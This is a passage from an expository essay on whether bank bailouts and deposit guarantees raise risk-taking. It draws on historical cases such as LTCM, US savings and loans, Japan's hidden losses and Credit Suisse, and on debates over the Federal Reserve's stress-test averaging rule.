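Research on the whole financial system is more favorable to the rescue. *Did TARP Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?* (Berger, Roman and Sedunov, 2020) found that the program reduced banks' contribution to the risk of a system-wide crisis, mainly because the new capital could absorb losses. *The (Un)Desired Effects of Government Bailouts* (Behr and Wang, 2018) found that rescued banks increased one form of lending to other banks by 77% relative to the average, which mattered because healthy banks were struggling to borrow. A rescued bank could therefore make riskier loans and still pose less danger to other banks than it would have with too little capital.

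The way a government gives help may also affect how much risk banks take. Duchin and Sosyura contrast their results with those of German capital injections, after which banks generally took less risk. In Germany the help was compulsory and went to the weakest 7% of banks, which then came under close supervision. American banks volunteered, and those approved learned that the government considered them worth supporting.

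### Deposit insurance in farm states before 1933

Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states passed laws to insure deposits at state-licensed banks. Nationally licensed banks in the same towns could not join. Calomiris and Jaremski (2019), in *Stealing Deposits*, could therefore compare insured and uninsured banks that shared customers and harvests, and compare both with banks in neighboring states.

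Calomiris and Jaremski used records of about 9,000 state and 1,900 national banks from 1900 to 1920. Between 1907 and 1912, deposits in state banks relative to those in national banks grew by 31% in the four states that adopted deposit insurance first, compared with 2% in neighboring states without it. The timing also suggests that insurance caused the shift. Nebraska and South Dakota passed insurance laws in 1909 that had no practical effect until 1911 and 1916 respectively, and large shifts in deposits came only when the insurance started.

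Depositors at uninsured banks paid attention to their bank's soundness, while insured depositors appeared to ignore it. Insured banks lent out more of their assets, kept less cash, and held little more capital than the law required. Crop prices almost doubled during the First World War, and insured banks in the counties that gained most received the strongest inflows of money. From 1914 to 1919, total bank deposits grew by 139% in the states that adopted deposit insurance early and by 90% in the comparison states. When crop prices fell in the early 1920s, the insured systems collapsed. The insurance funds relied on contributions from member banks and had no state guarantee, so depositors lost money despite their insurance.

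In a 2015 paper, Aldunate also found that insured banks attracted more deposits, but detected no effect on risk-taking or failures. The paper compared three pairs of states, using one year before insurance began and one year after. Calomiris and Jaremski argue that this sample was too small and too close to the wartime boom. They may be right, since a bank can take years to turn new deposits into bad loans. The disagreement shows how much the result depends on the states and years compared.

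### Savings and loans in the 1980s

Savings and loan associations were American lenders that used short-term deposits to fund long-term mortgages at fixed interest rates. When the Fed raised rates around 1980 to fight inflation, many of them had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old mortgages. Hundreds were insolvent, or would have been if their accounts had shown what the mortgages were worth.

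Their depositors had little reason to leave, because Congress had raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 in 1980. Congress then allowed the associations to make riskier investments. The insurance fund lacked the money to close all the insolvent associations, so supervisors let many stay open. Their owners had almost nothing left to lose, like the owners of the bank with equity of 2 in the earlier example, and some put insured deposits into speculative property.

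Between 1986 and 1995, 1,043 US savings and loan associations with assets of $519 billion failed. The clean-up cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. The original losses came from higher interest rates, so moral hazard explains only part of the cost. Deposit insurance made that part possible by letting insolvent lenders keep attracting money, and regulators' delay in closing them gave them time to use it.

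Even this expensive failure did not cause a depression, and insured depositors got their money back. The guarantee may have encouraged years of bad lending, but it may also have prevented a nationwide run on the associations.

### Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

About 94% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the insurance limit of $250,000 or otherwise uninsured. Two days after the bank failed, the government promised to protect all deposits there and at Signature Bank in New York. Shareholders and some bondholders received no protection. In May 2023 the deposit insurer estimated that covering uninsured depositors at the two banks would cost about $16 billion, which it planned to recover by charging other banks.

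Depositors would have had no reason to run on Silicon Valley Bank if they had been sure of a guarantee, so the expectation of a rescue probably does not explain why they had trusted it. The moral hazard concern is about future bank failures, because large depositors have now seen the government protect people like them.

Depositors did not immediately assume that the government's guarantee of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank would extend to other banks. First Republic, another Californian bank with many large depositors, lost more than $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter of 2023, and withdrawals continued after the government announced the guarantee. It failed on 1 May. JPMorgan Chase took over its deposits, so large depositors again avoided losses. A depositor who watched both cases could reasonably conclude that the government will probably help in the end, but that it is still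 safer to leave early. In that case, the guarantee could make depositors scrutinize their banks less in quiet times without preventing the next run.

### From riskier banks to larger crises

The strongest of these studies compare protected banks with unprotected ones over the same years. This helps to isolate the effect of protection, but it leaves out any effect shared by both groups. For example, the comparison would not show that a bailout stopped a panic that would have ruined every bank, or that it encouraged all banks equally to take more risk.

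When German savings banks dropped their riskiest customers, some of that risk may have moved to other banks. Gropp and colleagues noticed that credit risk tended to rise at the other German banks after 2001, which they attribute to the recession of 2002–03. If part of the rise came from customers the savings banks had turned away, total risk in the system fell by less than the savings banks' figures suggest.

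A system-wide crisis also requires many banks to get into trouble at the same time. Dam and Koetter's estimate implies that among 100 banks, a large increase in the expected chance of rescue would put about three more in distress each year. Healthy banks can absorb three failures with unrelated causes, but the danger is much greater if all 100 hold the same loans, as in theories of collective moral hazard. Duchin and Sosyura found some evidence of this shared risk. American banks approved for government aid added risk mainly in assets that do badly when the whole economy does. However, the study followed the banks only until 2010 and did not test whether a later crisis was worse.

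Comparisons between countries do cover whole crises, and Calomiris and Jaremski cite many that link deposit insurance to banking trouble. But they warn that governments may adopt insurance because risks are already growing, which would make insurance look more harmful than it is. Gropp and colleagues also list studies in which government protection had no effect on the stability of a country's banks, or even improved it. Of these cases, the collapse in the American farm states comes closest to showing that protection enlarged a crisis, though it involved small local banks that all depended on crops. German banks that were more likely to be bailed out got into trouble more often, but Germany had no system-wide banking crisis during the period studied, 1995–2006.

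## Whether small crises teach lessons that prevent large ones

A protected bank may take more risk, but the losses it avoided would not necessarily have made it careful. Small crises can protect an economy only if people learn from them and still remember the lessons when the next large shock arrives.

The lessons from small crises must also prevent more damage than those crises cause. In the first row of the break-even example, small crises cost an average of 0.3% of output a year and large ones 0.4%. Letting the small crises happen reduces total losses only if large ones would cost more than 0.7% a year without them, so the lessons have to prevent at least 43% of the damage large crises would otherwise cause. If each small crisis costs 1% of output instead of 3%, the lessons have to prevent at least 20%.

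### How Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund in Connecticut whose team included two Nobel laureates. In a typical trade, it bought a bond that few people wanted, bet against a similar but more popular one, and waited for the two prices to converge. Each trade earned little per dollar, so the fund borrowed heavily. According to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, it returned 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996.

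LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors at the end of 1997 without reducing its positions, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators. The bank in the risk-limit example did much the same when it paid out equity in a quiet market. LTCM's assets were a little over $125 billion in August 1998, and the table assumes they were $125 billion throughout.

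| | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payment to investors | $7.5 billion | 17 |
| 1 January 1998 | $4.8 billion | 26 |
| 31 July 1998 | $4.1 billion | 30 |
| 31 August 1998 | $2.3 billion | 54 |

The managers chose the first increase in leverage, but losses caused the later ones. On 17 August, Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Investors around the world sold risky bonds and bought safe ones, so prices that LTCM expected to converge moved apart in almost every market at once. The fund had spread its money across many countries but was making much the same bet in all of them. By the end of August, a further loss equal to 2% of its assets would have wiped it out.

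LTCM's managers called the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 18 September. They estimated that a default would cost the fund's 17 largest trading partners $3 billion to $5 billion. The New York Fed invited the main creditors to its offices, where they argued over who should pay. On 23 September, a group led by the investor Warren Buffett offered to buy the partners' stake for $250 million and put in $3.75 billion of new capital, but the offer lapsed over reported legal problems. That evening, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to invest $3.625 billion for 90% of the fund. The Fed lent nothing, and the fund repaid the 14 firms by the end of 1999.

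Fleming and Liu think that using private money reduced the moral hazard. It probably did, since the lenders paid for the rescue themselves. But the old owners kept 10%, worth about $400 million at the price the 14 firms paid, and they would probably have got nothing in a default. The Fed also cut interest rates three times in seven weeks, by a total of 0.75 percentage points, which helped investors who had made similar bets.

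Robert Rubin, then Treasury secretary, called the events of 1998 the worst financial crisis in fifty years, yet the American economy avoided a slump. This is close to the ideal case for the theory that small crises teach lessons that prevent large ones, because bankers were badly frightened and the public suffered very little.

### What changed between 1998 and 2008

The Working Group's report correctly identified three problems: risk models that relied too much on recent prices, lenders who felt safe because they held collateral, and markets that fell together, contrary to the models' assumptions. Lenders had tightened their terms for hedge funds after the rescue, but the report warned that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time", and all three problems returned in 2007–08.

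The Working Group proposed mild remedies. It wanted hedge funds to disclose more and lenders to watch them more closely. American Banker's *Clinton Panel* reported that the group decided against regulating the funds directly, partly because this might drive them abroad. Six months later, *Long-Term Capital Management*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that regulators still mostly examined firms one at a time and missed the connections between industries. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring most hedge fund advisers to register, but a court struck it down in 2006.

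Congress meanwhile loosened other rules, removing most of the remaining barriers between commercial banks and securities firms in 1999 and exempting most privately traded derivatives from regulation in 2000. In an interview quoted by the campaign group Better Markets, James Rickards, LTCM's former general counsel, said the United States had looked at a near-catastrophe and "decided to double-down". According to Hamilton (2007), in *President's Working Group Sets Out Guidance for Hedge Funds*, the Working Group's next statement on hedge funds came in February 2007. It again relied heavily on the funds' trading partners to manage the risk.

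Lenders do seem to have learned to be wary of hedge funds. The hedge fund Amaranth lost about $6 billion on natural gas in September 2006, more than LTCM had lost, and closed without endangering its lenders. LTCM's founder, John Meriwether, started a new fund that borrowed less. It lost 44% between 2007 and 2009 and also closed, but nobody had to rescue it. By then the banks' own mortgage bonds were the greater danger, and the lesson about hedge funds had given lenders no particular reason to distrust them.

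Bankers drew different conclusions from the 1998 crisis. One Goldman Sachs executive resolved never to depend on short-term funding again and got permission in 2004 to borrow for longer periods. Stanley O'Neal, who was Merrill Lynch's finance chief in 1998, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a longer panic would have irreparably harmed the firm. He later ran Merrill as it built up the mortgage holdings that cost him his job in 2007. In *Deregulation Redux*, a chapter of the Commission's report, Lehman's bankruptcy lawyer says hedge funds expected the Fed to save Lehman because the Fed had taken part in the LTCM rescue.

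A critic of stabilization can therefore argue that the rescue and the rate cuts kept bankers from learning the lesson. One case can't settle this, because nobody knows what bankers would have learned if LTCM had defaulted. But some banks lost much more than others in 1998, so researchers can at least check whether the banks with larger losses became safer.

### Two studies of banks after a bad experience

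Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, studied 347 American banks and securities firms with listed shares in both 1998 and 2006. The firms' shares fell by an average of 26% between 3 August 1998 and each firm's lowest point that year. Firms whose shares fell further in that period also tended to lose more in the next crisis, with each extra percentage point lost in 1998 associated with an extra loss of 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. If the worst-hit firms had learned the most from 1998, they should have done relatively well.

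The firms hit hardest in 1998 were also more likely to fail. Of the 347 firms, 26 (7.5%) had failed by the end of 2009. A firm whose 1998 return was one standard deviation (12.5 points) lower was 5 percentage points more likely to fail. Having the same chief executive in both crises made no detectable difference. Losses in 1998 did not predict returns in the calm years 2005–06, so the pattern seems specific to crises.

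Fifty-one firms were in the worst third in both crises. Before each crisis, they had about 30% more leverage than other firms and had grown much faster over the preceding three years. They also relied more on short-term funding, which made up 18% of their liabilities in 2006, compared with 8.5% at other firms. Since these habits were already visible in 1997, the deregulation that Rickards criticized can't fully explain the losses of 2007–08.

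Bouwman and Malmendier (2015), in *Does a Bank's History Affect Its Risk-Taking?*, found more signs of learning in the accounts American banks filed between 1984 and 2010. Banks that had survived being undercapitalized, meaning short of equity, later held more equity and took less risk, judging by their bad loans and the volatility of their earnings. The difference was still visible after 10 to 25 years.

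| | Fahlenbrach and colleagues | Bouwman and Malmendier |
|---|---|---|
| Bad experience | A large fall in the bank's shares in 1998 | Running short of equity and surviving |
| Later outcome | Share returns and failures in 2007–09 | Equity, bad loans and earnings volatility |
| Time between them | About 9 years | 10–25 years |
| Result | Hard-hit banks did worse again | Survivors were more careful |

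### How both findings can hold

The two experiences differed in severity. Bank shares rose by an average of 18% in the six months after their low point in 1998, so a manager could reasonably conclude that the bank's strategy had survived a severe test. A bank that runs short of equity may have to close, and its supervisors can order it to raise more. Ben-David and his coauthors found that distressed American banks reduced both leverage and risk in 1985–94 and again in 2005–14. This suggests that serious trouble changes behavior, but it doesn't show whether the bankers had learned something or supervisors had required the change.

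A bank can also become more careful and still do worse than its rivals. Suppose one bank had leverage of 15 before 1998 and cut it to 12 afterwards, while another stayed at 8 throughout. A 5% fall in assets would cost the first bank 60% of its equity and the second 40%. Fahlenbrach and colleagues would count the first bank as doing badly twice, although it would have lost 75% without the change. Their figures provide weak evidence of such partial learning. The 51 firms that did badly both times had reduced short-term funding from 27% of their liabilities in 1997 to 18% in 2006, while other firms had barely changed theirs. However, the 1997 data cover fewer firms, so the fall is uncertain.

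The persistence was also far from complete, since more than half of the firms in the worst third in 1998 avoided it in 2007–08. Fifty-one firms were in the worst third both times, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also acknowledge that some banks may have bought assets that looked safer but weren't. Some may have understood the danger but judged that, for their shareholders, fast growth with borrowed money was worth an occasional disaster.

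Bouwman and Malmendier's result could be partly due to selection. Suppose 100 banks run short of equity, and 30 of them are cautious by habit. If 10% of the cautious banks and 50% of the others fail, 27 cautious banks and 35 others survive. The cautious share rises from 30% to 44%, even though no bank has learned anything. Either learning or selection would make the financial system safer, but selection does so only through bank failures, 38 of them in this example.

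They also found that banks that saw many other banks fail then held less equity and took more risk, which counts against the idea that small crises prevent large ones. Perhaps the survivors took their own survival as proof of skill, or noticed that the authorities had helped. A small crisis hits only a few banks directly, so the reaction of the rest can matter more. If five banks out of 100 cut their risk by 20% and the other 95 raise theirs by 2%, total risk goes up.

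Other evidence on banks that watch a crisis is more encouraging. Jin, Liu and Nainar (2021), in *Organizational Memory and Bank Accounting Conservatism*, found that American banks reported bad news sooner, and set aside more money for loan losses, both after running short of capital themselves and after other banks failed in a crisis. A bank can do this and still make riskier loans, so this finding doesn't strictly contradict the earlier one. But together they leave it unclear whether watching a crisis makes a bank safer overall.

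### How long personal experience lasts

The lessons of a crisis may stay with the people who went through it more than with the bank. *CEOs' Prior Professional Experiences and Bank Risk* follows the careers of 658 chief executives of American banks from 1992 to 2022. Those who had worked at a distressed bank in a more junior job later ran banks with more capital and cash. Recent bad experiences had a stronger effect, while good ones had none. This supports the idea that lenders become less careful as memories fade, though cautious boards may simply prefer to hire such people. Exposure to the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s had a weaker effect than working at a bank in trouble, which suggests that it matters whether a crisis hits one's own firm.

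The best-known evidence on how such memories fade is Malmendier and Nagel's *Depression Babies*, which used American household surveys from 1964 to 2007 to test whether people who had lived through poor share returns avoided shares. To separate the effect of experience from that of age, they compared how the gap in share ownership between old and young changed over time. In the early 1960s, for example, only older people remembered the Depression. They also adjusted for income and wealth.

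Households' experience of past returns mattered a good deal to whether they owned shares. According to Gorman (2009), in *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking*, households near the top of the range of lifetime returns were 10.6 percentage points more likely to own shares than households near the bottom. Overall, 28.5% of households owned shares. The published version of the study adds that people with poor experiences were more pessimistic about future returns.

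Malmendier and Nagel use the crash of 2008 to show how the effect fades. American shares lost about 36% after inflation that year, compared with an average yearly gain of 8.2% since 1871. The table tracks the effect on someone who was 30 in 2009. The last column is based on the assumption that the effect on share ownership stays proportional to the effect on the person's average experienced return.

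| Age | Weight of 2008 in the person's experience | Effect on average experienced return | Effect on chance of owning shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.7% | −3.0 points | −6 points |
| 40 | 3.8% | −1.7 points | −3.4 points |
| 60 | 1.7% | −0.8 points | −1.5 points |

More than two-fifths of the effect disappears in ten years and three-quarters in thirty. Older people also react less to a new crash because they have more years of experience to weigh against it, so the people most likely to run a bank would change their minds least. This evidence comes from households deciding about their savings, and bankers may behave differently.

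The lessons were also specific to the type of asset. Poor returns on shares made people avoid shares but did not affect whether they owned bonds, and poor returns on bonds did not put them off shares. If bankers learn in the same way, a crisis in one market does little to prevent a crisis in another. Avoiding shares is not necessarily wise either, since someone who stayed out of the market for decades because of the Depression missed most of the postwar boom.

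### Five American panics before the Great Depression

The United States had major banking panics in 1873, 1884, 1890, 1893 and 1907, yet they did not prevent the crisis that began in 1929. This is evidence against the claim that frequent crises prevent large ones. The panics were also costly, and the Mercatus Center estimates that the one in 1893 cost 21% of a year's output.

Bankers did learn from earlier panics. New York banks settled payments through a clearing house, and in a panic its members accepted special certificates from each other instead of cash. This left them more cash for depositors, and if cash still ran short, they suspended withdrawals. But the panic of 1907 centered on trust companies, which competed with banks, held less cash and mostly did not belong to the clearing house. The defenses that banks had developed therefore did not cover most of the firms at the center of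 the panic.

The underlying problem was that the supply of cash could not grow when everyone wanted it. No single bank could fix this, so it took legislation. In 1908, Congress allowed groups of banks to issue emergency currency, which they used to contain a panic when the First World War broke out in 1914. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, forty years after the first of these panics.

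Between 1930 and 1933, about 9,000 American banks suspended business. Most small state banks had never joined the Federal Reserve and could not borrow from it directly, and some regional Reserve Banks refused to lend freely even to members. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that the creation of the Federal Reserve had also weakened an older defense. In 1907, banks had jointly suspended withdrawals, which stopped the runs before many banks failed. In 1930, they left the problem to the Federal Reserve. If Friedman and Schwartz are right, the reform led banks to give up a crude but effective safeguard for a better one that the Federal Reserve did not use.

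More than 600 American banks a year closed on average between 1921 and 1929, mostly in farming areas, but these small failures did not prepare the rest of the system for the Depression. A critic of stabilization might instead blame the Federal Reserve's early success, because bankers had no nationwide panic to learn from between 1914 and 1930. Yet Canada had fewer panics than the United States before 1914 and no central bank until 1935, and none of its banks failed in the Depression. Its few large banks had branches across the country, so a bad harvest in one province could not ruin them. The structure of the banking system seems to have mattered more than how often bankers had been through a panic.

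### Japan's hidden bank losses

Japanese share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, leaving many companies unable to repay their loans. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) describes how large banks often restructured loans in name only to keep insolvent borrowers in business. Officials also denied the problem. In February 1999, a vice minister of finance said it would be over "within a matter of weeks", and as late as 2002 the financial regulator insisted that banks had enough capital.

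International rules on minimum capital gave banks a reason to hide their losses, as Chicago Booth's *Zombie Lending in Japan* explains. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and equity of 8, and the rules require equity of 8% of assets. One borrower owes 5 but can repay only 2. If the bank admits the loss of 3, its equity falls to 5, and it must raise new capital or shrink its assets to 62.5. If it instead lends the borrower another 0.2 to pay the interest, its accounts show a profit of 0.2, while the hidden loss grows to 3.2.

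Keeping insolvent companies alive hurt their competitors. These "zombies", as economists call them, held on to workers and customers and kept prices low, which reduced the profits of healthy firms and discouraged new ones from starting. Caballero and colleagues classified companies as zombies if they paid less interest than even the safest borrowers would normally pay. As zombies became more common in an industry, its healthy firms invested less and hired fewer people. Productivity was also lower in industries with many zombies. An industry's decline may itself create zombies and reduce investment, so the banks may not have caused all of this correlation.

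Japan's experience is good evidence that hiding losses does harm, but it doesn't show any benefit from suffering them. The money was gone once borrowers could no longer repay, and concealment increased the loss and delayed the decision about who would bear it. Banks can instead write losses down without a panic or a wave of failures. From 2002 the Japanese government pressed the major banks to recognize their bad loans, and it supplied capital when the large bank Resona ran short in 2003. The share of bad loans at the major banks fell from more than 8% in 2002 to about 3% in 2005, without another banking crisis. Strong exports also contributed to the decline.

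Banks could have admitted their losses on troubled borrowers and still had good reason to lend more to some of them. Peek and Chakraborty, in *Lending to Unhealthy Firms*, distinguish Japanese companies that were short of money from those that were unproductive. Some of the supposed zombies were productive businesses with too much debt, and new loans may have helped them invest or reorganize.

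## Limiting the damage of a crisis while keeping its warning

Japan's major banks wrote down their bad loans after 2002 without a panic, so a country can sometimes find out what its banks have lost without going through a crisis. Doing this regularly is harder. The people who took the risk have to bear the losses, or bankers have little reason to avoid the next ones, and someone has to notice the weakness early enough to act. Governments have tried several ways of making risk-takers bear losses while protecting everyone else. Supervisors also run stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, hoping to get the warning before anyone has lost money.

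### Bagehot's rule

In May 1866, Overend, Gurney & Company, a large London firm that dealt in short-term business debts, asked the Bank of England for help. The Bank refused, and the firm closed. As the panic spread, the Bank lent heavily, at 10% interest, to others that could offer good security. Walter Bagehot, the editor of The Economist, argued in *Lombard Street* (1873) that central banks should make this their rule in a panic, lending freely to solvent banks at a high rate, on collateral that would be good in normal times.

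Suppose a solvent bank borrows 20 for three months at 10% instead of the usual 4%. The panic costs its owners an extra 0.3, which they can afford, but they would rather have kept more cash and avoided it. An insolvent bank doesn't have enough good collateral, so it closes, and its owners and creditors take the loss. The panic still reveals which banks were weak without ruining the others.

The comparison between north and south Mississippi supports lending freely but gives little evidence about charging a high rate. The rule is also hard to follow, because the value of collateral in a panic depends partly on whether the central bank will lend against it. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve accepted government bonds as collateral at face value, so a bond with a market price of 85 could secure a loan of 100. It charged only slightly more than the market rate.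 These loans prevented forced sales, but they also spared banks that had ignored the risk of rising interest rates.

Borrowing from the central bank can make a bank look weak, so banks may avoid it until it is too late. The Federal Reserve therefore waits about two years before publicly naming the banks that use its regular emergency lending, though supervisors learn at once which banks needed help.

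### Capital buffers that rise in booms

In the risk-limit example, a quiet market allowed the bank to raise its leverage. A countercyclical capital buffer is meant to do the opposite. Under the international Basel III rules, regulators can require banks to hold extra equity when credit is growing fast, usually up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, which count risky assets more heavily than safe ones. When trouble comes, regulators remove the requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The banks' owners still bear the losses. The warning comes from credit data, so no bank has to fail first, but regulators must be willing to act on it while business is good.

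In 2000, Spain began making banks build up buffers against loan losses in good years. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) found that in the later crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer raised a bank's lending to firms by about 9 percentage points, and that the firms kept more of their workers. But the policy didn't stop Spain's housing boom, and the buffers were far too small for the losses that followed. In 2012 the government had to borrow about €41 billion from other euro countries to support its banks.

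Regulators have not always used the tool. When the pandemic began in March 2020, British regulators had a buffer of 1% to release, but American regulators had left theirs at zero.

### Debt that absorbs losses, and plans for orderly failure

A bank can also issue debt that regulators may convert into shares or write off if the bank fails. In this example, the bank loses 10 on its assets.

| | Assets | Deposits | Loss-absorbing debt | Equity |
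|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 100 | 85 | 8 | 7 |
| After the loss | 90 | 85 | 8 | −3 |
| After conversion | 90 | 85 | 0 | 5 |

The regulator cancels the old shares and replaces the bondholders' debt of 8 with new shares worth 5. The old owners lose 7, the bondholders lose 3, and the bank can stay open with its deposits intact. Bondholders can't join a run, because their bonds don't fall due for years, but they have a reason to watch the bank. If they begin to worry, the price of their bonds falls, and everyone can see it.

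Since 2008, regulators have made the largest banks issue a lot of this debt and plan for their own orderly failure. The plans describe how payments and other vital services would continue while the authorities sell or close the rest of the bank.

European authorities used these powers on the Spanish bank Banco Popular in June 2017. They wiped out its shareholders and about €2 billion of its bonds, then sold the bank overnight to its rival Santander for €1. Depositors lost nothing and the government paid nothing. Later that month, Italy committed up to €17 billion of public money to wind up two banks in the Veneto region, and protected their senior bondholders. Governments may therefore choose a bailout even when they have the power to impose losses, which gives bondholders a reason to watch banks less closely.

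### Credit Suisse in 2023

Credit Suisse was a much harder test because it was one of the world's most important banks. After years of scandals and losses, customers withdrew about 110 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022. Yet the bank's main capital ratio was 14.1% at the end of that year, comfortably above the requirement. On 15 March 2023, its largest shareholder ruled out investing more, and the share price plunged. Four days later the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs.

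FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds. The holders of these bonds got nothing, while shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received 3 billion francs, less than half of what their shares had been worth on the Friday before the sale. The bond contracts allowed for a write-off, but many investors had not expected bondholders to lose everything while shareholders were paid. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that FINMA had lacked a legal basis for the write-off, and FINMA appealed.

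The authorities had also prepared a plan for orderly failure, which would have converted more than 50 billion francs of other bonds into shares. They rejected it because they feared it would spread panic in already nervous markets. Instead, the central bank provided very large loans, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on some of the assets it took over. That August, UBS gave up the guarantee without having claimed anything.

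The bonds absorbed losses, and depositors and taxpayers were unharmed. But holders of the other bonds have now seen a government avoid imposing losses on them even though it had a plan ready to do so. The episode also raises doubts about capital ratios as a warning, because customers and investors had been losing confidence for months in a bank whose official figures looked sound.

### The American stress test of 2009

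In early 2009, investors couldn't tell which large American banks were solvent, so they assumed the worst. The authorities examined 19 of them, estimated what each would lose in a recession deeper than forecasters expected, and published each bank's results. According to Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, ten banks needed a total of $75 billion in extra capital. Nine raised what they needed from private sources within six months. Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and insurance against the default of large banks became much cheaper.

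Michael Barr worked at the Treasury at the time, so he is not a neutral judge of the test. Other support was also helping banks. Barr acknowledges that the government's backstop played a big role in the test's success. Because public money was available to any bank that couldn't raise its own, the authorities could announce a large shortfall without starting a run. When banks sold new shares, their existing shareholders gave up part of their ownership, and taxpayers bore the risk that private investors would refuse to buy.

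A European test in 2010 was much less convincing. It covered 91 banks and found seven short of capital, by a total of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but Ireland needed an international rescue before the end of the year, largely because of its banks. The test's scenario was too mild, and some European governments would have struggled to cover a large shortfall if the test had found one.

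A stress test can also miss a danger because its method goes out of date. Barr cites Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. Their official stress test became a routine calculation and missed the growing risk, and the government took control of both companies in September 2008.

Banks can also prepare for the test instead of a recession. In the late 2010s, some American banks bought cheap short-term protection against a slump like the one in the official scenario. According to Barr, this reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, renewing the protection would have become far too expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice, but it shows how a test can lose its value as a warning once banks know the scenario.

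### The Federal Reserve's averaging rule

Since 2020, the annual American stress test has helped determine how much capital each large bank must hold. The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks this year against a recession in which unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, and commercial property prices fall by 39%. The test projects how far each bank's capital ratio would drop. The bank's stress capital buffer is that drop plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets.

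On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to base the buffer on the average of a bank's last two tests, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The new method starts in 2028, so that only models already open to public comment will count. The board will also ask for comments on the scenarios every year and on major model changes. It expects the changes to roughly halve year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

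Leaving dividends aside, suppose a bank's tested need jumps from 3% to 6% and later falls back.

| Year | Need in the latest test | Averaged requirement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| 2 | 6% | 4.5% | 1.5 points too low |
| 3 | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| 4 | 3% | 4.5% | 1.5 points too high |
| 5 | 3% | 3% | 0 |

For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the shortfall in year 2 is $7.5 billion. The errors cancel over the five years, but the bank has too little capital just after it has become riskier and too much just after it has become safer. If the need had instead alternated between 3% and 6% for no good reason, the average would have stayed at 4.5% and might have been the better estimate.

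### Bowman's case for steadier requirements

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, criticized the stress test in October 2025 for its "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and lack of openness (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Banking groups had sued the Federal Reserve over similar complaints in December 2024. Bowman says the reforms keep the test sensitive to risk and will reassure the public that capital requirements reflect the risks banks take.

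The Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, the April 2025 proposal for averaging, argues that a bank whose requirement suddenly rises may have to sell new shares at a bad price or cut lending. If the test result changed only because this year's scenario differed from last year's, borrowers would suffer for no good reason. A steadier requirement gives banks time to build capital from their profits. The Federal Reserve would drop the averaging when a merger or another major change makes the older result misleading.

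The Fed acknowledges in its proposal that requirements would respond more slowly. A requirement that takes effect in October normally relies on nine-month-old accounts from the previous December. Averaging results over two years would raise the average age of the information to 15 months, and also moving the start to January, as proposed, would raise it to 18. Adriana Kugler, then a Fed governor, voted for the proposal but was concerned about this delay, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*.

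Banks may also respond by choosing to hold less capital. Suppose a bank keeps 1 percentage point more than it needs in case its requirement jumps. If the jumps become half as large, it may decide that half a point is enough, and its total capital falls even though its requirement hasn't changed. The Federal Reserve's proposal lists smaller voluntary cushions as a possible benefit, because banks could use the capital for lending. Barr considers them a danger, because banks would have less to spare when losses arrive. This resembles the models in which calmer conditions lead to thinner safety margins, except that here it is the capital requirement that becomes steadier.

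### Barr's dissent

Barr cast the only vote against the 2026 rules and warned that they would weaken both the test and the banks. His earlier objections, in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), concern publishing the models and scenarios more than the averaging. He argues that banks will buy assets whose risks the published models underestimate. If they all buy the same ones, the test could create a shared weakness. He also expects banks to object only to the parts of the models that raise their requirements, so that public comments gradually weaken the test.

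Barr estimated that changes to three of the models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about 1 percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve said that changes to its model of bank income would largely offset this increase. Barr doubts that the offset would last, because the new income model relies on the banking industry's own estimates.

Barr would prefer to set capital requirements separately from the stress test, high enough to replace the buffer that the test now provides. Supervisors could then try several scenarios a year and change them freely without altering every bank's requirement. The Federal Reserve has already explored a recession with high inflation in this way. Barr accepts that requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely, and that supervisors would need the will to act when a test went badly.

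### De Lucchi's criticism

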